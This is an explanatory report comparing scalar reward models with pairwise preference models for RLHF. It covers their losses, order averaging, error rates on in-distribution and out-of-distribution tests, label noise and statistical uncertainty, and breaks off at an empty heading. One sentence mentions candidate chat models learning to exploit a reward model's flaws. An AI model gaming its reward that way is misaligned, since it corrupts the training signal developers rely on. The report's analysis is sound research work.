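# Scalar reward models and pairwise preference models: which picks the preferred response more reliably

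## What is the difference between a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a language model's answer is. Developers need one because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. So they collect many such judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use the model in place of the people. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

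A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs the probability that the first answer is better. Both can be used to choose between two answers, and both can make mistakes.

Scalar reward models and pairwise preference models both usually learn from comparisons rather than absolute ratings. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason in *RLHF Workflow*, which is that human raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options.

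### One comparison, two models

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. Answer A acknowledges the stress and suggests one practice run and a choice of one or two main points. Answer B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. If an annotator prefers A, the record of that judgement consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ (A) and the rejected answer $y^-$ (B). A training set contains thousands of such records. The annotator can also be a language model, as in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

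Developers build a scalar reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. The original layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer, called a linear head, turns the state at the last token of the answer into a single number, $r(x, y)$.

The annotator never assigned a number to either answer, though, so training needs some link between scores and choices. The Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from a 1952 statistics paper, supplies it. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns that fraction into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising,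 on average over the dataset,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model's probability that A is better is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The annotator preferred A, so the loss on this record is 0.37. Had the annotator preferred B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the next training step would have pushed the scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

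The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that the shift can also differ between prompts. For example, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer to another leaves the loss the same. A score of 1.2 therefore means little on its own, and this training gives no grounds for comparing it with the score of an answer to a different prompt.

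A pairwise preference model starts from the same records but takes both answers in one input. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chat models, set the two designs side by side. They initialised one model of each kind from Llama 3.1 70B and trained both on their preference data. For the pairwise model they placed the better answer at random in the first or the second position. Let $s(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the model's output, and let $t$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the answer listed first and 0 otherwise. The loss is the ordinary one for a yes-or-no classifier:

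$$-\big[\,t \log \sigma(s(x, y_1, y_2)) + (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x, y_1, y_2))\big)\big].$$

When the annotator prefers the first answer, this formula reduces to $-\log\sigma(s(x, y_1, y_2))$, which is the scalar loss with $s$ in place of the gap between two scores. The designs differ in what can go inside $\sigma$. A scalar model has to use the difference between two scores, each computed without access to the other answer, while a pairwise model can use any function of the two texts. If the answers differ in a single line of arithmetic, a pairwise model can in principle base its output on that line, but a scalar model has to score each answer as a whole, and the two scores may not reflect the difference.

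Because a scalar model subtracts one score from the other, swapping A and B changes its 0.69 to exactly 0.31. Its scores also put any number of answers in one consistent order, aside from ties. A pairwise model guarantees neither property, and its outputs can even form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Xu and colleagues note that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ideal training leads the pairwise model to the true score differences. The two designs would then agree on every pair. In practice, they can disagree because people's preferences may not fit a single score per answer, which favours the pairwise design. They can also disagree because the training data may be too limited for either model to reach its ideal. This could favour either design, since the less constrained pairwise model can fit more patterns in the data, including accidental ones.

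### A numerical head, or the letters "A" and "B"

Developers get the probability from a pairwise model in two common ways. One is to add a numerical head, much as in a scalar model. Xu and colleagues join the prompt and both answers into one sequence, then pass the network's internal state at the last token to a head that outputs $s$.

The other way keeps the language model's own output layer. Dong and colleagues write each record as an instruction that contains the prompt, then one response under the label "A" and another under the label "B", and they fine-tune the model to produce the letter of the better one. At use they skip the generated text and look at the probabilities of the two letters, $p_A$ and $p_B$. A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so the two need not add up to one, and Dong and colleagues take

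$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

as the probability that the first response is better. With 0.45 on "A" and 0.30 on "B", for instance, the result is 0.60. The letters here stand for positions. If the blunt answer to the nervous presenter comes first, it goes under the label "A".

*PaTaRM* (2025), which proposes a hybrid of the two designs, notes that developers also train some pairwise models to write a critique comparing the answers, rather than only output a letter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), treats a model's type of output as separate from the number of answers it takes. A reward model can take one answer or two, and in either case it can output only a number (a discriminative model) or generate text from which the verdict follows (a generative model).

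An experiment that compares a scalar model with a linear head to a pairwise model that writes out its reasoning changes two things at once. If the pairwise model wins, it may be because of the reasoning rather than the pairwise format. In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, generative models typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model, at least in some reasoning tasks.

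### Order averaging

A pairwise model has to receive the answers in some order, and the order can affect the output. Suppose the model gives answer A a 0.62 probability of being preferred when A comes first and 0.48 when A comes second. Just changing the order then makes B the winner, with a probability of 0.52.

Order averaging means running the model on both orders and taking the mean, which here is $(0.62 + 0.48)/2 = 0.55$ for A and therefore 0.45 for B. The two figures now add up to one whichever answer comes first, and A wins. Averaging the raw outputs $s$ before applying $\sigma$ gives nearly the same figure here, and for two orders it always gives the same winner. Order averaging requires a second run of the model for every pair, a step that a scalar model doesn't need.

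Developers also try to reduce order effects during training. Dong and colleagues and Nie and colleagues randomise the order of the responses, while Xu and colleagues include every pair in both orders, with the label flipped. These measures stop position from predicting the label in the training data, but the trained model can still have a position bias (a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list) because nothing forces it to give the same judgement in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, warns that inconsistent judgements of the same pair could lead to contradictory rewards in training, and notes that evaluating both orders adds to the computation pairwise comparison requires.

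A pairwise model's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers averaged over both orders of the answers. If they tested only one order, the example above counts as right or wrong depending on which answer came first.

### Names that mislead

The term "preference model" has no settled meaning in the literature. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses it for what this report calls a scalar reward model. Lambert does too, putting the heading "Bradley-Terry RM (Preference Model)" over a description of a model that takes one answer and outputs one number. Dong and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, use it for a model that takes two answers at once. Nie and colleagues call both kinds preference models and distinguish them as "pointwise" and "pairwise".

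Even the term "pairwise" can mislead, because scalar models also train on pairs. At one point Lambert uses "Bradley-Terry pairwise model" for a model with the scalar loss. The reliable way to tell the two types apart is by how many answers the model takes at once when someone uses it.

A prompted judge differs from both scalar reward models and pairwise preference models. It is a general language model that someone asks to score or compare answers, without training it on preference data for that purpose. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its evaluation, and end with a verdict for one assistant, the other, or a tie. Findings about such a judge may not apply to a pairwise preference model, or the reverse, even though both take in two answers together.

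Two results show why that is risky. Dong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a public collection of labelled pairs. With prompting alone, it picked the wrong answer on 55.7% of pairs, which is worse than chance. After training as either a scalar or a pairwise model, it was wrong on about 35%. Xu and colleagues report a gap in the other direction on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can notice subtle changes of content and ignore style. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out long reasoning before its verdict, was wrong on 21.1% of pairs as a prompted judge. A trained scalar model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was wrong on 53.4%. A small prompted model can thus do much worse than a trained one, and a large prompted reasoning model can do much better. Neither gap is evidence about whether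 a trained model should take in one answer or two.

### What people use them for

Both designs can label pairs, choose among many answers and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues label pairs with a scalar model, which ranks several fresh answers to each prompt, and the best and worst become a new training pair. Best-of-N sampling keeps only the top answer out of N. In reinforcement learning, the scalar score can serve directly as the reward. Nie and colleagues use it this way, but they evaluate candidate chat models with both designs, partly to catch any that have learned to exploit the flaws of one. Xu and colleagues get rewards from a pairwise model by averaging each answer's estimated advantages over the other answers in its group. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers, which is one of the reasons Dong and colleagues gave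 for ranking with a scalar model.

### Error rates and kinds of test

The usual measure of reliability is simple. Take $N$ labelled pairs, let the model pick an answer from each, and count how often it picks the one that the label marks as worse. That share is the error rate. Many papers report its complement, accuracy, which LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, write for a scalar model as

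$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. For a pairwise model the condition is a probability above 0.5 for the preferred answer. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

The measure ignores confidence, so it counts one error whether a model gives the worse answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. It also treats the label as correct, so where annotators were careless or have unusual tastes, a sensible choice can count as an error.

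An error rate also depends heavily on where the pairs come from. An in-distribution test uses pairs the developers held out of the training dataset. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts or answers from a different source. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) divides out-of-distribution tests into prompt shift, where the questions change, and response shift, where the questions stay similar but different models write the answers.

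LeVine and colleagues tried to separate these two shifts by machine translation. They took a small scalar model trained on comparisons of English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The error rate was 27.7% with everything in English, 29.7% with translated prompts, 34.3% with translated summaries and 35.6% with both. Translation is an unusual kind of shift and they tested only one model, so the sizes of these increases may not carry over to other cases. But the results suggest that unfamiliar responses can hurt a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do.

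Held-out prompts are prompts that do not appear in the training data. They may come from the same source as the training prompts, in which case the topics, the annotators and the models that wrote the answers are usually the same too. They may also come from a new source, where any of these can change, which makes them a harder test.

An in-distribution test may even include prompts the model saw in training. Lambert reports that people ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, so a single prompt could produce up to 36 pairs. Splitting such a dataset at random by pair will put the same prompt, and often the same answer, in both the training and test sets, and only splitting by prompt prevents this overlap.

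Lin and colleagues show how much a scalar model's error rate can differ between data sources. They trained one on UltraFeedback, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Its error rate was 22.5% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and averaged 34.4% on five other datasets. Across those five, it ranged from 25.6% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, to 42.0% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

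Unfamiliar material explains only part of that increase, because some datasets are harder for every model. When Lin and colleagues trained the same base model on HH-RLHF itself, it still picked the wrong answer on 29.6% of the held-out HH-RLHF pairs. Training on UltraFeedback instead added about 12 percentage points to that error rate, less than the roughly 20-point gap between the UltraFeedback model's error rates on the two datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model did about as well as a model trained on Chatbot Arena data, which had an error rate of 25.9%.

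Out-of-distribution tests also vary in how much their data differs from the training data. Lin and colleagues count Nectar, another of the five datasets, as a new source, even though some of its prompts come from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 annotated both datasets. The more similar the two sources are, the less strict the test is. A fair comparison of scalar and pairwise models also requires the same training pairs and the same test for both.

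## How often does each choose the wrong response on data like its training data?

When the test pairs come from the same source as the training data, the pairwise model is more accurate in most published comparisons, by about two to four percentage points. But in the largest set of matched runs, from 2026, the two designs are equally accurate on chat data, and the scalar model is more accurate on instruction following and mathematics. With human labels on summaries or chat, both designs usually choose the response marked as worse for a fifth to a third of pairs, so the difference between them is small compared with either one's error rate.

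### Two early tests on Reddit summaries

Two early comparisons used the same collection of human judgements, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used about 64,000 of these judgements to fine-tune T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, once as a scalar model and once as a pairwise model. The pairwise model read the post and both summaries and output "A" or "B". It picked the rejected summary on 26.8% of the validation pairs, against 28.7% for the scalar model. The team had expected the pairwise model to do better because the labellers had also compared the summaries side by side.

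Their scalar model was trained in a nonstandard way, though. They split each pair into two separate training examples, trained the model to output "Good" for the preferred summary and "Bad" for the rejected one, and used the probability of "Good" as the score. The usual Bradley–Terry loss only requires the preferred summary to score higher than the other one. This model had to learn absolute judgments that no labeller had made. If a labeller chose between two excellent summaries, one of them still became a "Bad" example, and a summary that won one comparison and lost another appeared under both labels. Some of the 1.9-point gap may therefore come from this training target rather than from scoring each summary separately.

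In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues avoided that problem by training their scalar model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained both the scalar and pairwise models on 92,820 examples, starting from T5X-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. At its best point in training, the pairwise model reached a test accuracy of about 0.78 and the scalar model about 0.76, or error rates of roughly 22% and 24%. A larger base model would probably not have changed these results much, since the pairwise model improved little when they went from 3 to 11 billion parameters.

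A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs without improving on new ones. Munos and colleagues plot training and test accuracy for both designs, but they discuss only the peak test accuracies and don't say which model overfits more. Those peaks aren't enough to tell, because overfitting also depends on training accuracy. Even if the pairwise model did overfit more, it still picked the preferred response more often on these test pairs.

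Both teams reported the best result from a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and chose it using the same pairs they reported it on. The best of several noisy measurements is usually a slight overestimate. Since this affects both models, most of the bias should cancel out when comparing them, but if one model's accuracy fluctuates more between checkpoints, its best result will be overestimated more.

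### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires the same base model as well as the same training pairs. Otherwise, one model may do better only because it started from a better base model.

The two models should also get a comparable number of updates, which is hard to arrange because developers often show a pairwise model every pair in both orders. With the same batch size and the same number of passes through the data, that model gets twice as many updates as a scalar model that sees each pair once per pass. If a researcher fixes the number of updates instead, the pairwise model makes half as many passes through the data.

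The results also depend on how well each model is tuned. Zhao and colleagues used the same default learning rate for both designs, but that rate may suit one design better. Researchers who propose a new method may also spend longer tuning their own model than the baseline.

The pairwise model's outputs should be averaged over both response orders, since otherwise its error rate includes mistakes that a second run could have removed. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, a ByteDance paper that proposes a training method called Pairwise-RL, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report that their pairwise model had an error rate of 31.7% with the responses in one order and 31.6% in the other. Averaging the two outputs for each pair reduced it to 30.5%.

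Averaging the two orders can change the choice only when they disagree. One order is then right and the other wrong, and the average follows whichever was more confident. The average had an error rate just over one point lower than either order alone, so the more confident choice was right more often than not. If the orders disagreed on 10% of the pairs, for example, the more confident choice would have had to be right on about 62% of those.

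Averaging over both response orders is part of using a pairwise model properly, so it belongs in a comparison of which trained model picks the preferred response more reliably. It could still be considered unfair to the scalar model, which would produce the same score on a second run. Xu, Zuo and colleagues liken the averaging to an ensemble, in which several models vote. A comparison using the same amount of compute might therefore allow the scalar side two separately trained models.

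### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Zuo and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 261,760 human-labelled comparisons and tested them on an internal Chinese dataset with the same kind of responses as the training data. The scalar model chose the wrong response 34.2% of the time, and the pairwise model 30.5%. This 3.7-point gap falls to about 2.5 points without averaging over the two orders in which the responses can be presented to the pairwise model.

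The two models differed in more than the number of responses they read. The pairwise model answered "yes" or "no" to a question about the two responses using the language model's original output layer, which the paper presents as an improvement in its own right. The baseline was a traditional scalar model. The pairwise model also had an extra training term that penalised inconsistent answers when the order of the responses was swapped. The 3.7-point gain reflects all these differences together, and a pairwise model with a plain numerical head might have gained less.

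Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a small example from outside language in *ReinDriveGen*, a system that generates driving videos. They wanted a model to judge how realistic the generated cars look. To get training pairs without human labellers, they generated each scene several times with less and less guidance, which made the cars look progressively worse. In each pair, they labelled the version with more guidance as better. The scalar and pairwise models both used the same frozen image model with a small trainable network on top, and the pairwise network had order averaging built in. On the test set, the pairwise model was wrong on 5% of pairs and the scalar model on 9%.

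Zhang and colleagues restricted the scalar baseline's scores to between 0 and 1, which is unusual for a scalar model. They then took the logistic function of the difference between two scores to get the model's confidence in its choice. The difference can't exceed 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model could never be more than 73% confident. Its loss could not fall below 0.31, even when it ranked a pair correctly. The restriction doesn't stop a model from ranking two images correctly, but it may have made training less effective.

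The most informative comparison is by Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. They trained both designs from four base models on each of three datasets. The first was a sample of HH-RLHF, with 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. The second covered instruction following (14,407 and 784 pairs) and the third mathematics (16,252 and 841 pairs). The scalar model used the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairwise model followed a design called GRAM, which outputs the letter of the better response without writing out any reasoning. Their accuracies correspond to these error rates, in percent:

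| Base model | HH-RLHF, scalar | HH-RLHF, pairwise | Instructions, scalar | Instructions, pairwise | Maths, scalar | Maths, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.9 | 32.6 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.1 | 31.3 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 31.3 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 28.1 |

On HH-RLHF, the scalar models choose the wrong response 32.1% of the time on average, and the pairwise models 32.0%. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) also reports near-equal results for the two designs on in-distribution pairs.

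On the other two datasets, the scalar model is more accurate with every base model. The maths result is surprising because a pairwise model can in principle compare two solutions line by line. The training and test questions for maths came from different collections, so this result is not purely in-distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data rarely contains two responses side by side, and that judging both at once is inherently harder.

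That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits the numbers, that some of the pairwise training runs failed. Three of the four pairwise models score within half a point of chance on instruction following. The accuracy reported as 50.0% may have been lower, because the team recorded anything below 50% as 50%. On this dataset, the larger model in each family makes fewer errors than the smaller one as a scalar model but more as a pairwise model. If the only problem were that reading two responses is difficult, we would expect the larger models to do better. A poor learning rate or an unsuitable prompt could produce this pattern, and testing several training settings would help distinguish the explanations.

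Feng and colleagues may also have averaged over the two response orders in a way that helped the pairwise models less than the averaging in Pairwise-RL did. They evaluated both orders and averaged "the results". If they averaged the two accuracies rather than the model's two outputs for each pair, they stopped position bias from distorting the measurement, but the pairwise model didn't get the benefit of using its more confident choice when the two orders disagree. Xu, Zuo and colleagues gained just over one point from this. A gain of that size would put the pairwise models slightly ahead on HH-RLHF, but it is far too small to close the gaps on instruction following.

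### Judges that write out their reasoning

J1, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason before it judges, and has a version for each design. In the pairwise version, the model reads both responses, writes a comparison and picks the better one. In the pointwise version, the model reads one response, writes an evaluation and then gives a score. This version is rewarded in training when it scores the preferred response higher.

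Feng and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise judges from the same four base models. On HH-RLHF, the pairwise judges were wrong on 34.7% to 39.0% of pairs and the pointwise judges on 40.7% to 45.1%. The pairwise judge's error rate was 5 to 8 points lower with every base model. This may be because a pointwise judge can give both responses the same written score, which earned no reward in training, while a pairwise judge has to name a winner. Nearly all of the judges were close to chance on instruction following and maths. The main exception was a pointwise judge based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was wrong on 41.6% of maths pairs.

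On HH-RLHF, each of these judges did worse than the ordinary scalar model trained from the same base model. This does not settle how well J1 itself performs, because the re-implementation used small models and left out the supervised training that often comes before reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues did not let the judges vote over several attempts.

Their own proposed model also reasons about one response at a time. Its score is the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. It had the lowest error rate for every base model and dataset, ranging from 27.8% to 31.5% on HH-RLHF. Part of its training objective gives more weight to pairs the model currently gets wrong. When the team removed this weighting from the Llama 3.2 3B version, the error rate rose from 29.5% to 40.9% on HH-RLHF and from 18.4% to 37.9% on maths.

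Both versions of that model read a single response, so the number of responses read can't explain the difference. On HH-RLHF, changing the training objective changed the error rate by 11 points, while switching between the ordinary scalar and pairwise designs changed it by less than one point.

Researchers also tend to find that the design used in their own method is more accurate. Munos and colleagues, Xu, Zuo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all built their methods on pairwise models and found them more accurate on in-distribution tests. Feng and colleagues built theirs on scoring one response at a time and found the scalar design more accurate on two of three datasets. This need not reflect bad faith, since researchers may choose the design that works better on their data or spend longer tuning the one they care about.

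### When the label is the problem

Human labels are often debatable. Suppose 85% of people would prefer summary A to summary B, and the dataset records the choice of one person selected at random. The label will favour B 15% of the time, and a model that picks A will then be marked wrong even though most people agree with it. If every pair were like this one, a model that always picked the summary most people prefer would have an error rate of 15%.

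Researchers can estimate this noise by asking two people to label the same pair, but the rate at which they agree is easy to misread. Suppose two labellers agree on 75% of pairs. It is tempting to conclude that no model can have an error rate below 25%. That is only true in an extreme case, where people are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the other half. If instead all pairs are equally contentious, and a share $q$ of people prefers the more popular response, two labellers agree with probability

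$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.75 gives $q = 0.854$, so a model that always sides with the majority would be wrong on 14.6% of pairs. With 75% agreement, the lowest possible error rate could therefore be anywhere from 14.6% to 25%. Zhao and colleagues don't report an agreement rate for the pairs on which they measured error, so it is hard to tell how much of the 26.8% a better model could remove.

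Munos and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter pairwise model only on pairs with high-confidence labels, and its error rate was about 22%. Zhao and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter pairwise model had a higher error rate on similar summaries. Cleaner test labels are a likely reason the smaller model made fewer errors, although the two teams also used different amounts of training data.

On HH-RLHF, all eight of the ordinary models that Feng and colleagues trained had error rates between 30.8% and 32.9%, whatever their size or design. The labels may limit how low the error rate can go, but they can't fully explain these results, because the team's reasoning model had an error rate of 27.8% on the same test pairs.

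Noise also makes two models look more alike than they are. Let $e$ be a model's error rate against correct labels, and suppose a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped. The measured error rate is then

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,e.$$

With 15% of labels flipped, the measured difference between two models shrinks to 70% of its true size. The 1.9 points between the models in *SLiC-HF* would correspond to a true difference of 2.7 points. This assumes that flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs, which is unrealistic. Neither choice is a mistake when a pair is tied, and people disagree most about pairs that are nearly tied. Models probably have the most trouble with those pairs too.

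### How much of a gap could be chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different error rate. With $N$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If a model is 75% accurate on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval around its measured error rate of 25% is about 22.3% to 27.7%.

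The measured difference between two models includes the uncertainty of both. If each had its own sample of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points. Two equally good models would then show a gap of two points or more about 30% of the time. A two-point gap would need around 3,750 pairs per model to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

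Researchers normally test both models on the same response pairs, which allows a paired test. This is more sensitive because it uses only the pairs that exactly one model gets wrong, excluding noise from pairs that are easy or hard for both. If there were 100 such pairs out of 1,000 and they split 60 to 40, the two-point gap would have a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 1.9 for an unpaired test.

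This is difficult to apply to the comparisons that favour the pairwise model, because Zhao and colleagues, Munos and colleagues, and Xu, Zuo and colleagues give their accuracies without the number of test pairs. If the test set for Pairwise-RL had 1,000 pairs, the gap of 3.7 points would be about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired test. The Nash Learning accuracies are also rounded, to "around" 0.78 and 0.76, so the gap between them could be anything from one to three points.

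Feng and colleagues give the sizes of their test sets. None of their gaps on HH-RLHF exceeds 0.8 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. On instruction following, the gaps for three of the four base models are more than three standard errors, even without a paired test, so the particular sample of test pairs is unlikely to explain them.

Training the same design again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. More test pairs would not remove this variation, and only repeated training runs show how much it matters. In these comparisons, the four base models of Feng and colleagues come closest to repeated runs. On HH-RLHF, the pairwise model was more accurate than the scalar model with both Qwen models and less accurate with both Llama models.

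## Does the comparison change on prompts from new sources?

In one large matched comparison on prompts from new sources, the pairwise model was clearly better at maths and code, with an error rate of 5.3% on reasoning questions against 13.6% for the scalar model. On chat and safety, the two designs stayed within two points of each other. The advantage may not come mainly from reading both responses together, because the pairwise models that generalise best also give their verdict in words, through the language model's original output layer, and the most accurate of them write out their reasoning first.

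### One training mixture, tested on RewardBench

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has just under 3,000 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs are mostly easy. In Chat Hard, the worse response often looks attractive but doesn't do what the user asked. Safety tests whether a model picks the refusal when a request is dangerous and the real answer when it is harmless. Reasoning covers maths and code.

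Dong and colleagues trained a scalar and a pairwise model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both learned from the same mixture of ten public datasets, with about 849,000 pairs in total. Their accuracies on RewardBench correspond to these error rates, in percent:

| Category | Pairs | Scalar | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| Safety | 740 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
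| Reasoning | 1,431 | 13.6 | 5.3 |

The scalar model leads on Chat by only about four pairs, and the pairwise model leads on Chat Hard by only about three. The gap on Safety is little more than one standard error. The gap on Reasoning is about seven standard errors if the pairs are independent, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reasoning pairs came from a new source, but about a quarter of the training pairs were also maths, code or logic problems. The result therefore shows that the pairwise model learned more from its reasoning data, or applied more of what it learned to new problems. The test didn't measure how either design would perform on subjects missing from the training data.

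It also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' matched runs, in which the scalar model was more accurate on maths with all four base models. Feng and colleagues trained on about 16,000 maths pairs, while Dong and colleagues had more than 200,000 reasoning pairs. A pairwise model may need many examples before it can compare two solutions well, but nobody has tested this by varying the amount of data in one experiment. Some of Feng and colleagues' pairwise runs may also simply have failed.

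Dong and colleagues trained the pairwise model with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 128, and the scalar model with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 512. Those settings may have been sensible for each design, but with one run per design it is impossible to tell how much of the 8.3-point gap a better-tuned scalar model would close.

The training data probably matters more than the design. Dong and colleagues also tested an older scalar model, based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained on much less safety and reasoning data. It was wrong on 37.6% of the reasoning pairs and 45.0% of the safety pairs. The newer scalar model's error rates were 24 and 33 points lower. Some of that improvement came from a better base model, but Dong and colleagues attribute much of it to the added data.

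### Training on a single dataset

A broad mixture of training data makes generalisation easier, since a new test is likely to resemble something in it. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on RewardBench. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of general instructions and answers, and UltraInteract, which contains worked attempts at maths, code and logic problems.

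All the models started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. The scalar model used the Bradley–Terry loss. PairRM, a design other researchers published in 2023, and the model Mahan and colleagues call GenRM both read two responses together. GenRM outputs the letter of the response it picks as better. STaR-DPO, another version of GenRM, writes a comparison of the two responses before it gives the letter.

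STaR-DPO learns from its own attempts. The model writes several comparisons of a pair, and the training label shows which of them reached the right verdict. Training then makes the successful comparisons more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so. Mahan and colleagues also tested the original Llama model as a prompted judge that writes out its reasoning. These are the error rates in percent, with the last column showing what happened on RewardBench's reasoning pairs after training on UltraInteract:

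| Model | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 26–27 | about 6 | above 50 |
| PairRM | 26–27 | about 6 | above 29.2 |
| GenRM | 26–27 | about 6 | 29.2 |
| STaR-DPO | 26.1 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| Prompted judge | 32.3 | 31.2 | 23.4 |

The scalar model, PairRM and GenRM were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from UltraInteract, and all three did far worse on the new source, RewardBench. They each made more errors there than the prompted judge, which had no preference training. STaR-DPO was the least accurate of the trained models on UltraInteract but by far the most accurate on RewardBench.

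The scalar model did worse than guessing, so it must have learned some feature that goes with correct solutions in UltraInteract and with incorrect ones in RewardBench. That feature could be related to who wrote the solutions. Language models wrote the solutions in UltraInteract, whereas RewardBench's maths pairs compare a correct solution by a person with an incorrect one by a language model. A scalar model that had learned what a good machine-written solution looks like might give the human one a low score. Mahan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

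After training on UltraFeedback, the differences were smaller. GenRM was wrong on 21.1% of RewardBench pairs and STaR-DPO on 18.1%, and both did better than the scalar model and PairRM. Much of STaR-DPO's lead came from the Safety category, where its error rate was 9.0%, compared with 18.2% for PairRM.

The abstract claims that GenRM outperforms Bradley–Terry models by 10–45% on out-of-distribution tasks. But "GenRM" there refers to the models that write out their reasoning, so the range does not estimate how much a plain pairwise model gains over a scalar one.

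### What causes the improvement?

PairRM made more mistakes than GenRM on RewardBench after training on either dataset, even though it also reads both responses and had the same base model, training data and learning rate. This suggests that reading both responses is not enough to make a model generalise.

The most likely difference between PairRM and GenRM is the output. The original PairRM has a numerical head, while GenRM answers with a letter. Mahan and colleagues list the optimiser settings for their version of PairRM but don't describe its architecture, so they may not have kept the numerical head.

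Keeping the original output layer could help because the model can already judge a little before training starts. Without any training or written reasoning, the Llama model chose the right letter for 60.6% of RewardBench pairs. A new numerical head starts with no such ability and must learn everything from the preference data, including patterns that hold only in that dataset.

GenRM's prompt may also help by giving the model some guidance on unfamiliar questions. It includes instructions to judge impartially and not to favour a response for its length or position, and it lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance.

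The same uncertainty applies to the comparison by Dong and colleagues. Their two models differed in output as well as input, so the drop from 13.6% to 5.3% reflects both changes. A model that reads one response and answers with a word, without reasoning first, would help separate their effects. The scalar model in *SLiC-HF* worked this way, but the paper compared it with a pairwise model on data like its training data.

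#### Written reasoning

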